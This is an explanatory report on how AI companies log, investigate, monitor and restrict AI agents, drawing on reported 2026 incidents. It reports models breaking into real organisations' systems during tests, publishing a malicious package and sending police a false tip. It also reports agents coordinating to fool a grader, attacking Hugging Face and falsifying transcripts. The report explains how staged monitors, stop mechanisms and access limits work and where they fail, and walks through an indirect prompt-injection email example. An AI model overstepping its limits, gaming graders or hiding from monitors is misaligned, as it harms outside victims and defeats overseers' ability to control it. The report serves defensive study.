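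Nian and colleagues reviewed earlier research and tools for overseeing agents, and found only two approaches with any way to detect tampering with the record. They also report 617 security flaws in six well-known open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. This evidence about logging is indirect because the scan looked for security flaws, but records from software that accepts unchecked input are hard to trust.

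The delay from better logging appears to be small. Nian and colleagues measured a tool that checks each action before it runs and then writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per action, so an agent that took 2,000 actions in a ten-hour run would lose about 17 seconds. However, members of the group built the tool themselves, and the group has not yet shown a complete audit of a working system.

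Without a proper log, investigators can recover only part of what happened. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signature in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in groups of four to six agents, and 21–24% in a harder test with every agent's identifier removed. The method cannot show whether an agent broke a rule, and it cannot repair an altered record.

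Investigators also depend on logs from the software that agents build, which are separate from records of the agents' own actions. If an agent writes a payment system that records nothing, nobody can later trace a theft through it. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, studied log statements, the lines of code that make a program record what it is doing. They compared 4,550 code changes by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source projects.

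In 58.4% of the comparable projects, agents changed logging less often than people did, though the typical gap was modest, at about 16%. Where both groups changed log statements, agents changed about 30% more of them per 1,000 lines of code, largely because agents tended to make smaller code changes. In large changes, the two groups changed log statements at almost the same rate.

Developers made requests about logging for only 61 (4.7%) of the 1,308 agent changes whose instructions the researchers could see. Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents failed to comply 67% of the time, but that figure matches a sample of only 15 requests in task descriptions, of which agents followed 5. Agents followed just 3 of the 36 requests to add logging that came from projects' general instruction files, though some agents may never have received those files. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to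 logging in agents' code.

The samples are small, but the result fits the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent also did not follow a written instruction. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks that block code without adequate logging. These checks work whether or not the agent has read the instructions.

### The break-ins in Anthropic's records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

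The models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice target to find a hidden piece of information. A misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the real internet. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had existed for about three months when staff started to look for it. They found it within a day or so.

The victims' own systems did no better. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it had reached by the end of the month had noticed the intrusion, so whatever their logs contained had not led anyone to act.

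The first search also missed a case. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic explained that it had used AI agents to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. One transcript, by then about seven months old, recorded a break-in in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

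Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reported that it found no others of similar or greater severity.

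People could not have done this work by hand. At one minute per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, and some of these runs lasted more than a day. Using a model makes the search possible, but serious incidents are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them. The four known incidents involved seven runs. If the reviewing model had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to sort through about 9,200 false alarms to find those seven.

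The result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but less so about other dangers. If an agent damaged a file inside the company, its transcript might contain no web address, and the first scan would miss it. Finding the four known incidents again is also a fairly weak test of the search, because its designers already knew about them.

### What the transcripts could prove

Even a complete transcript can mislead. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. Its main evidence was the models' chain of thought, in which they often said so. In September, it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

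An experiment with one of the transcripts contributed to the change. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Researchers showed the tool results from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the original run. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on with its task.

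Researchers can also use a transcript to restart a model from a chosen point and see whether it acts the same way again. In one of the three incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company, which the July report treated as an encouraging sign. When researchers restarted the model from that point many times, it backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The original record was accurate, but it showed only one of many possible outcomes, and Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been lucky.

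Such experiments need the full transcript, not just a log of commands and times, because the model must receive everything it had seen up to that point. Even with full transcripts, Anthropic at first wrongly reported that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. On 10 September it corrected the number to one.

### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of an unsolved killing. It had been told to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases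 and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It disclosed the incident on 9 October. The police had also missed the tip, because the email announcing it had gone to spam. They never passed it to investigators, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Bot Mutiny reported.

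A search for break-ins could easily miss a run like this, because filling in a web form is an ordinary action and the model had permission to use the web. The harm came from what it wrote, so a reviewer would have to check whether the model was deceiving someone outside the company. Logs can preserve evidence of a danger that nobody has thought of, but a search for known dangers may miss it.

The tip also came to light after Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. Either the search did not include this run, or the reviewing model missed the tip or judged it less serious than a break-in. The October disclosure covered other incidents too. Bot Mutiny described models exploiting software flaws on outside servers, and The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) described unsanctioned manipulation of some government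 websites. Some of these incidents may have happened after the search, or Anthropic may consider them less severe. Still, the disclosure makes the September result less reassuring.

### The Hugging Face attack in OpenAI's transcripts

Most of the timeline below comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined OpenAI's records of the attack. The times may be slightly wrong because the investigators had to reconstruct some of them from other data.

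| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8, evening | An agent in an OpenAI cybersecurity test posts the first message on an unauthorised message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents are using it. |
| 9 | Agents begin large joint projects to fool the program that grades their work. |
| 10 | Some agents start trying to get into Hugging Face. |
| 11, early morning | Agents obtain data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others turn to the attack. |
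| 11, afternoon | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 12, morning | Many runs have ended, and activity against Hugging Face falls sharply. |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses the attack. |

The records contained a clear warning nearly three days before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, so any conversation between them was a sign that something had gone wrong. The agents discussed their discovery openly in their written reasoning, where one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

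The public learned of the attack ten days after agents first ran code on the servers. OpenAI must have known earlier, since it had to find out what had happened before announcing it. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity on 12 July to the end of many runs, including those of the agents coordinating the attack, and to a lack of results that would help the agents cheat. So the drop is not evidence that anyone had read the logs in time.

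The transcripts were much more useful for explaining the attack. The agents' reasoning and messages suggested that they were interested in the grader because many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Without the transcripts, the attack might have looked like an attempt to steal the test answers. A server log at Hugging Face could show which files an agent opened, but not why. It would be the better record of what the agents took or changed there, so a full account needs logs from both companies.

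The reconstruction also had limits. The investigators received more than a thousand transcripts and had to use automated classifiers to sort the messages. The classifiers were especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to fool the grader from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories.

Wijk and colleagues also found small falsified parts in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. When agents explained why they were interested in changing transcripts, they said they wanted to fool the automated grader and did not mention people. But a falsified transcript can mislead a human investigator just as easily. A hash chain would reveal only changes made after the software recorded an entry. To detect entries that were false from the start, investigators would need an independent record for comparison.

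### Evidence afterwards and protection at the time

The transcript of the PyPI incident also contained an early warning. Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 of a run that lasted 1,881 actions. Around action 80, it noted that the registry seemed to be on the real internet and that publishing the package there would be a real attack. It then decided it was probably in a simulation, but it did not publish the package until about action 1,400. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program reading the transcript during the run would probably have had hours to prevent the publication.

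Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling can catch common problems but easily misses rare ones. If a company reviews a random 5% of its transcripts, it has a 5% chance of including an incident that occurred in a single run. For an incident spread over four runs, as one of Anthropic's was, the chance of including at least one of those runs is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The reviewer would then still have to recognise the problem.

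The fastest response came from outside the company. PyPI's automated security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it, and the model had used access from one of them to get into a security company's database. The removal was much faster than the weeks or months it took to find these incidents in the logs, but still too slow to protect the security company.

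Late discovery has some value. Anthropic warned the organisations it had reached and helped them repair the damage, and a company that learns of a stolen password can change it before someone else uses it. The findings also led Anthropic to change its tests. Discovery helps least when the harm is immediate. If the Philadelphia police had taken the false tip seriously, they could have spent weeks investigating it before Anthropic looked at its logs.

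Logs can also deter people from misbehaving, because they know they may be held accountable. It is less clear that logs deter AI agents. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face believed that the grader would read their transcripts, and attacked anyway. Preventing this kind of harm requires a monitor that reads the log while the agent is still working and can stop the run. At the speed and scale of these incidents, the monitor has to be automated.

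## Can automated monitoring stop an AI system before it does harm?

An automated monitor can stop an AI agent in time if it is running on that agent, recognises the danger and acts faster than the harm develops. In the Hugging Face attack, the right monitor was not running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". A day is ample time to stop a run, but OpenAI made this estimate itself, after studying the incident, and a security team still has to tell real alerts from false ones.

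### Why monitors work in stages

Suppose an AI company has 10 million agent runs a day. Even at one minute per run, reading them all would take about 21,000 people working eight hours a day, so the company has to use other AI models to read them.

Even for AI models, reading every run carefully takes a lot of computing. A thorough reviewer has to process the whole transcript and reason about it, which might take half as much computing as the run itself. Reviewing all 10 million runs this way would use as much computing as 5 million extra runs. If a check that used almost no computing first picked out one run in a thousand, the thorough reviews would use only as much as 5,000 extra runs. Doctors screen for rare diseases in the same way, giving everyone a cheap test and then a scan or biopsy to the few with suspicious results.

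A run that passes the initial low-compute check never reaches the later stages, so designers tend to make that check oversensitive and rely on the later stages to clear the false positives.

### The layers of OpenAI's system

Before the July attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its leading models and on its most advanced training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company then built a broader system, which it outlined in August. The version it described in October has four automated layers, numbered zero to three, followed by a human response.

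Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that detects a pattern in those numbers. Researchers collect activations from examples in which a model does something bad, such as cheating, and examples in which it does not, then adjust the probe until it can tell the two apart. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. The model calculates its activations anyway, so probes add little work and OpenAI can run them on every token.

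There is some evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal misbehavior as it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. It sells tools for examining the insides of models, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

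A probe does not depend on what the model writes, which helps if the model's written reasoning is misleading. But it can only find the kinds of pattern its makers trained it to find. A probe trained on examples of cheating might not flag an agent that sends the police an invented witness account.

When the probes flag something, a model-based reviewer (Layer 1) checks it. Cases that still seem worrying go to an investigative agent (Layer 2) and then to a fuller automated investigation (Layer 3). Each stage uses more computing than the one before. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any visible reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI has them look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

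In August OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. The rule doesn't cover models that only produce text, which can do less damage directly. The checks add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity they cover.

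### From an alert to a stopped run

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. Under the rule OpenAI published in August, those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

The 30-minute rule calls for a pause when staff are unsure about an alert. Without it, someone who receives an ambiguous alert at three in the morning may want to gather more information before interrupting an expensive training run, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. But the rule is only an expectation placed on staff, who could ignore it or clear an alert too readily.

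This half-hour comes on top of OpenAI's 30-minute target for sending the alert, so about an hour could pass between detection and a decision to pause. Any delay in detecting the activity would add to that.

Control Room then carries out the decision. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped.
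2. Control Room marks that job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request, so the agent can't decide on its next action.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room on every request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. Depending on how serious the risk seems, a monitor can alert staff or pause a job directly, without waiting for a person to respond.

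These two routes leave an agent very different amounts of time to act. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package had 1,881 actions and lasted between 10 and 34 hours, or one action every 19 to 65 seconds. At that pace, an agent could take one or two more actions in 35 seconds, but about 55 to 190 in an hour. Either delay would have been short enough to prevent the harm in that run, because the first warning came more than a thousand actions earlier, but both would have been too long to save the PocketOS database.

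If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, it is also designed to block all requests from the jobs it controls until it is working again. An agent that managed to disable Control Room would therefore cut off its own access to the model. But an ordinary fault could interrupt a lot of harmless research. 凤凰网 reported that this rule covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and that the company is extending it to other research.

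Stopping a model's output does not undo what the agent has already done. A program it started on another computer may keep running, and any password it stole remains compromised. Staff have to deal with those effects separately, which is easier if the logs show exactly which systems the agent accessed.

Control Room applies only to research. OpenAI has other ways to shut down its public products, which run on a more centralised system. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides OpenAI's safeguards by stage. The company relies mainly on sandboxes during research, monitors closely when staff use a model, and defends against both misuse and misalignment once the public can use it. For large public releases, OpenAI considers the model's own alignment the main protection against misbehaviour, and values misalignment monitoring mostly for showing how its models misbehave.

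### Ten dangerous runs in ten million

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if the danger it looks for is rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is how often the danger occurs.

Suppose 10 of the company's 10 million daily runs are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Fewer than one in a thousand alarms would come from a dangerous run.

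The general formula is:

**share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Here p is the share of runs that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous runs that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. In the example, p is one in a million, d is 0.9 and f is 0.001, so about 0.09% of flagged runs are dangerous.

If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the company would need more than 200 people working eight hours a day to check them all. They would see roughly 1,100 false alarms for every real one, and would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking properly.

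Cutting the monitor's false positive rate by a factor of ten would remove about 9,000 of its 10,000 false alarms. Catching more dangerous runs would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught all of them would raise only 10 true alarms among the 10,000 false ones.

A second review stage can achieve this. Suppose a more careful reviewer examines each flagged run, clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones. The last row of this table adds a third stage with the same accuracy.

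| | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous runs missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one stage | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
| After two stages | 8.1 | about 100 | 7.5% | 1.9 |
| After three stages | 7.3 | about 1 | 88% | 2.7 |

With two stages, the alarms become manageable. Two or three people could check about 108 of them in a day, and roughly one in 13 would be real. With three stages, nearly every alarm would deserve an urgent response.

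Adding stages also lets more dangerous runs through. The company would miss about one a day with one stage and nearly three with all three, because each stage discards some dangerous runs along with the false alarms. It could catch more dangerous runs by making the later stages less strict, but then people would have to check more false alarms.

The 30-minute rule also depends on this balance. A team that received one false alarm a day could pause work whenever it was unsure, but a team that received 100 would have to clear them all quickly or keep pausing harmless work.

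Real results show a similar pattern. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs, but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. About 40% of the alarms were therefore real, a far higher share than in the invented example. The share would be lower if the same monitors were looking for something rarer than reward hacking, because there would be fewer true alarms and about as many false ones.

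The study also tested whether AI models could spot sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They detected it 71–81% of the time, but all of the cases were synthetic, so the rate for real ones could be quite different.

The invented example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each dangerous run as a separate event. Dangerous runs can be connected, as they were in the Hugging Face attack. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of noticing the problem in any one of 50 connected runs, and its failures were unrelated, it would have a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). An investigator who followed up that alarm could then find the other agents.

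Failures are often related, though. Agents that run on the same model and share messages are likely to reason in similar ways, so if the monitor misjudges one of them, it may misjudge them all.

### Anthropic's test on its own incidents

In September, Anthropic tested whether its monitors and other safeguards would have caught the break-ins it found in its records. None of these safeguards was active during the break-ins. Companies normally switch off protections against hacking when they test how well a model can hack, because the protections would interrupt the test.

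| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors, which can block an action | Caught the behaviour "reliably" |
| Cybersecurity classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New offline monitors, which read the chain of thought | Missed the gravest incident and caught the others |

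The result for the live monitors is the most relevant, because Anthropic built them to protect its own research and testing, but it is also the least precise, since "reliably" could mean 90% of attempts or 99.9%.

The result for Claude Fable 5's classifiers is less impressive than it looks. The classifiers are meant to stop customers from using the model for cyberattacks, so they would probably also have blocked harmless runs in which the model attacked only the practice target. Such a filter would ruin a hacking test. A company running one needs a monitor that allows attacks on the practice target but stops the same attacks on other computers, which is much harder.

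Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent continue without asking the user to approve each action, and uses a classifier to block actions that look dangerous. The classifier failed in one of the three cases, so a company shouldn't assume that a safeguard designed for everyday programming will also work in unusual situations.

The offline monitors failed in the incident that worried Anthropic most, when Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody could get hurt. Anthropic is trying to make these monitors more robust.

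Anthropic's own staff had made much the same mistake in July, but fresh copies of the model that saw only the tool results mostly did not. One possible remedy is therefore to add a monitor that sees only the actions and their results. It would be a mistake to stop reading the reasoning altogether, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

### Why a test on known cases flatters a monitor

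When a company tests a monitor on past incidents, its engineers already know what went wrong. They may have designed the monitor with those incidents in mind, even if they did not adjust it to fit the particular transcripts. The monitor can then do well on the test but still be bad at detecting new kinds of danger.

The known cases are also probably easier to catch than the unknown ones. A company can only test its monitors on incidents someone has found, and people tend to find the more obvious ones first.

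Three incidents are too few to measure a detection rate. A monitor that caught only half of such incidents would have a one in eight chance of catching all three. A test that includes only dangerous runs also can't measure false positives.

Recorded agents also can't react to a new monitor. An agent under live supervision might notice that the monitor had blocked it and try another approach, as OpenAI's long-running model often did when it met a barrier. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents, so they provide little evidence of how well the monitors would work against an agent that was trying to evade them.

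OpenAI avoided part of this problem when it tested the live monitor for its long-running model. It had the model retry a small number of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place, rather than only giving the monitor old transcripts. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The comparison is rough because the model did not always misbehave in the same way the second time.

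"Low severity" seems too mild for one of the missed cases. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it could run, not because the monitor stopped it. A company that wants to know how good its monitors are should judge a missed action by what could easily have happened as well as by what did.

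Companies can make tests harder by creating synthetic attacks, which are artificial transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. These can cover dangers that have not yet occurred, but their writers may not imagine what a real agent would do, or may make the attacks too obvious.

OpenAI's October publication describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current activity inside the company, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. Audits could reveal problems that nobody has thought to simulate, but they can miss rare ones because they examine only a sample. In the invented example, the two-stage system missed about two dangerous runs a day. Auditors who examined 10,000 random runs a day would come across one of them about once every 500 days.

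### Reading the model's mind

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on it being honest and reasonably complete. Anthropic acknowledges that language models do not always write down everything that influences them, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts.

Henry argues that this is a reason to look at what a model computes as well as what it writes. He notes that neither OpenAI's report on the attack nor the independent investigation mentions any analysis of the model's activations. The investigators could not run the main model after the attack. OpenAI's new probes would provide some evidence from activations in a future incident.

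Evidence from a model's internal workings may not be strong. Henry also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques for studying those workings perform poorly on large models doing long, complex tasks, where monitoring matters most. Anthropic's study of activations in the Claude Mythos 5 incident only "weakly suggested" that what the model wrote differed from its internal state.

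Training can also make a monitor less useful. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave without writing anything suspicious. Alerts fall in both cases, so developers can't use them to tell which has happened. OpenAI research from 2025, as summarised by OpenTools, found that punishing a model for its "wrong thoughts" might teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI's October publication has a section on how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide or evade.

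The more directly a developer trains an AI system on a monitor's alerts, the less it can trust that monitor afterwards. Yet the alerts are useful training data, because they are examples of exactly the behaviour the developer wants to remove. Keeping some monitors entirely separate from training would help, though the developer would have to give up some of that data.

The problem also affects how companies judge their models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company measures alignment with fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and internal use. A model that learned to avoid detection would seem better aligned on the monitoring measure. The other two might reveal the problem, unless the model also behaved differently when it recognised a test.

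### What companies disclose

Outsiders know little about how well any of these systems work. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be the only AI companies that had published anything about their offline monitoring of agents used inside the company. Neither had published enough for anyone else to calculate how much harm that monitoring would catch.

Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached a human reviewer. The two numbers can differ because later filters can discard a transcript that an earlier monitor flagged. In the invented example, the first stage flags 90% of dangerous runs, but only 73% are still flagged after the third. If a company published only the 90% figure, the figure would be accurate, but readers would think the monitoring worked better than it did.

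OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported as concerning. But employees may notice only the obvious cases, so the monitor's overall detection rate could be well below 100%. If they reported 20 incidents and overlooked 80 subtler ones, a monitor could flag all 20 and still miss most of the misbehaviour.

To judge such a system, an outsider would need to know:

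- what share of AI activity the company monitors, for each way it uses its models;
- what share of realistic synthetic attacks reaches a human reviewer;
- how often the reviewer recognises the attack and escalates it;
- how much time passes between the attack and its detection.

These figures roughly correspond to coverage, detection and response in the formula from the first section. A company could publish them without revealing how its monitors work, though precise coverage figures might help an attacker or a future model find gaps. The company could give the precise coverage figures to an auditor privately and publish a range.

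Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has disclosed more about its coverage rules and response times. These disclosures are mostly requirements and targets, which its actual performance may not meet. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that two outside testers found a number of gaps in the company's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. The testers did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making, so their findings can't show how well the present system works.

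## Do limits on what an AI agent can reach prevent harm?

Access limits can prevent harm that a monitor would miss, because they block anything that isn't permitted, whether or not it looks dangerous. But they can't stop an agent from misusing the access it has, and they work only if they are set up correctly. All four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records happened in test environments that the company wrongly believed were cut off from the internet.

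### One hostile email

Suppose Alice asks an agent to work through a to-do list in her email, which includes summarising her recent emails and sending her the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent opens the 20 latest emails, one of which is from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it may still deliver the summary, so Alice would have no reason to suspect anything.

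Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this example. The attack works because the model receives Alice's request and the stranger's email in a single text and cannot reliably distinguish her instructions from material it should only read. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied mix trusted and untrusted text this way.

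Alice's employer could start by giving the agent its own account, so it doesn't work under her name with all her permissions. *Balancing speed and safety*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends a dedicated credential (a password or digital key) with narrower permissions than the person's own. This wouldn't protect the inbox if the agent's account could send email. But it would keep the agent out of the payroll system, and the employer could cancel the agent's account without locking Alice out.

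Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft. If a hostile email tricked an agent into revealing its key, a key that expired after 15 minutes would be much less useful to the attacker than one that lasted a year. For similar reasons, AI companies have been reducing standing access, meaning permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. Anthropic, for example, reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data.

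Under least privilege, the agent's account could read email and post on Slack but not send email, so the attempt to forward the inbox would fail. But the agent also couldn't send an email the next day, when Alice wants it to answer a customer. Many services also don't offer such narrow permissions. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current agents as all-or-nothing: a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar has to let it read, change and delete the others too.

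Rules checked before each tool call can be much more precise. Software between the model and its tools checks each request against a list of permitted ones and refuses any that don't match. For this job, the list might let the agent read the 20 latest emails and message only Alice on Slack. Sending email isn't on the list, so the software refuses that request and returns an error, and the agent carries on with the summary.

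If the hostile email got the agent to delete files or install a program, a sandbox would contain the damage. It would not protect the inbox, because the agent needs access to Alice's email account to do its job. A network closed by default, in which the agent can reach only approved addresses, would stop it from uploading the inbox to the stranger's website. But the agent could still forward emails through the company's own mail service, which has to be on the approved list.

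Where the software enforces a limit also matters. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that handled incoming text had the same privileges as the code that enforced the rules on files, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could interfere with enforcement. The agents also relied partly on written security guidance, which the model can fail to follow. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but that some things people want agents to do are inherently insecure.

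### Rules that change during the task

A fixed list of rules would not work well for Alice, because nobody knows what the job requires until the agent has read her to-do list. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, therefore uses a language model to write the rules and update them as the agent works:

1. From Alice's request alone, the model writes a rule that lets the agent search for the to-do email and do nothing else.
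2. Once the agent has read the list, the model proposes new rules for reading recent emails, looking up Alice's Slack details and posting on Slack.
3. Once the agent knows Alice's Slack name, the model narrows the last rule so that the agent can post only to her.
4. After the agent reads the hostile email, the model may be fooled into proposing a rule that allows it to send email.

The second and fourth steps widen the agent's permissions, so they need approval. The third only narrows them, so it takes effect automatically. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect without approval only when

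**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

which means that every call the new rules allow was already allowed under the old ones. A logic program checks this condition. Unlike a language model, it doesn't interpret the email, so nothing written there can persuade it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, *AgentDojo* (2024) and ASB. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks, 27 attacker goals and 70 tools, in settings such as banking, travel and office work. ASB has ten scenarios and five types of attack. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. Two further tests on AgentDojo used other models as the agent.

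| Benchmark and agent | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The last two models already resisted most attacks because of their training. Progent still stopped more than 90% of the attacks that remained, so training and access limits seem to stop different attacks.

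These limits do little to reduce agents' usefulness. Shi and colleagues report that agents with Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents without it, and completed more when under attack. A cruder method, which picks the necessary tools at the start and removes the others, did worse on both safety and usefulness. It has to allow or block the whole email tool, whereas Progent can allow emails only to one address.

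Trying to detect hostile text can be much more disruptive. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 61% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks while under attack, but only 32% with a detector that looks for injected instructions. The study also found that some of the benchmark's attacks overwrite information the ordinary task needs, such as the details of a bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent can't complete the task under any defence. This makes scores for usefulness under attack somewhat too low for every method.

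Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. If attempts succeeded independently, 100 hostile emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Without Progent, two emails would have had about the same chance (1 − 0.601² = 64%). Progent is a large improvement, but an attacker can easily send 100 emails. Real attempts are also not independent, since an attacker who finds a message that works can reuse it on other people.

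Most failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped every attack. But writing rules for every task takes a lot of work, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they do it.

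### Finer permissions and separate models

AC4A addresses the all-or-nothing problem by letting each application divide its contents into a hierarchy, such as years, months and days in a calendar. A permission allows an action on part of the hierarchy, such as reading October 2026 or creating events on 15 October.

When the agent tries to do something, AC4A works out which permissions it needs and subtracts the ones it has:

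**remaining = needed − granted**

AC4A allows an action only if the agent has permission for everything the action would access. Suppose the agent wants to read the events for 15 and 16 October, but Alice has let it read only the 15th. AC4A refuses the request because her permission doesn't cover the 16th. If she had granted access to all of October, AC4A would allow it. AC4A checks each kind of action separately, so permission to read a day's events doesn't let the agent change them.

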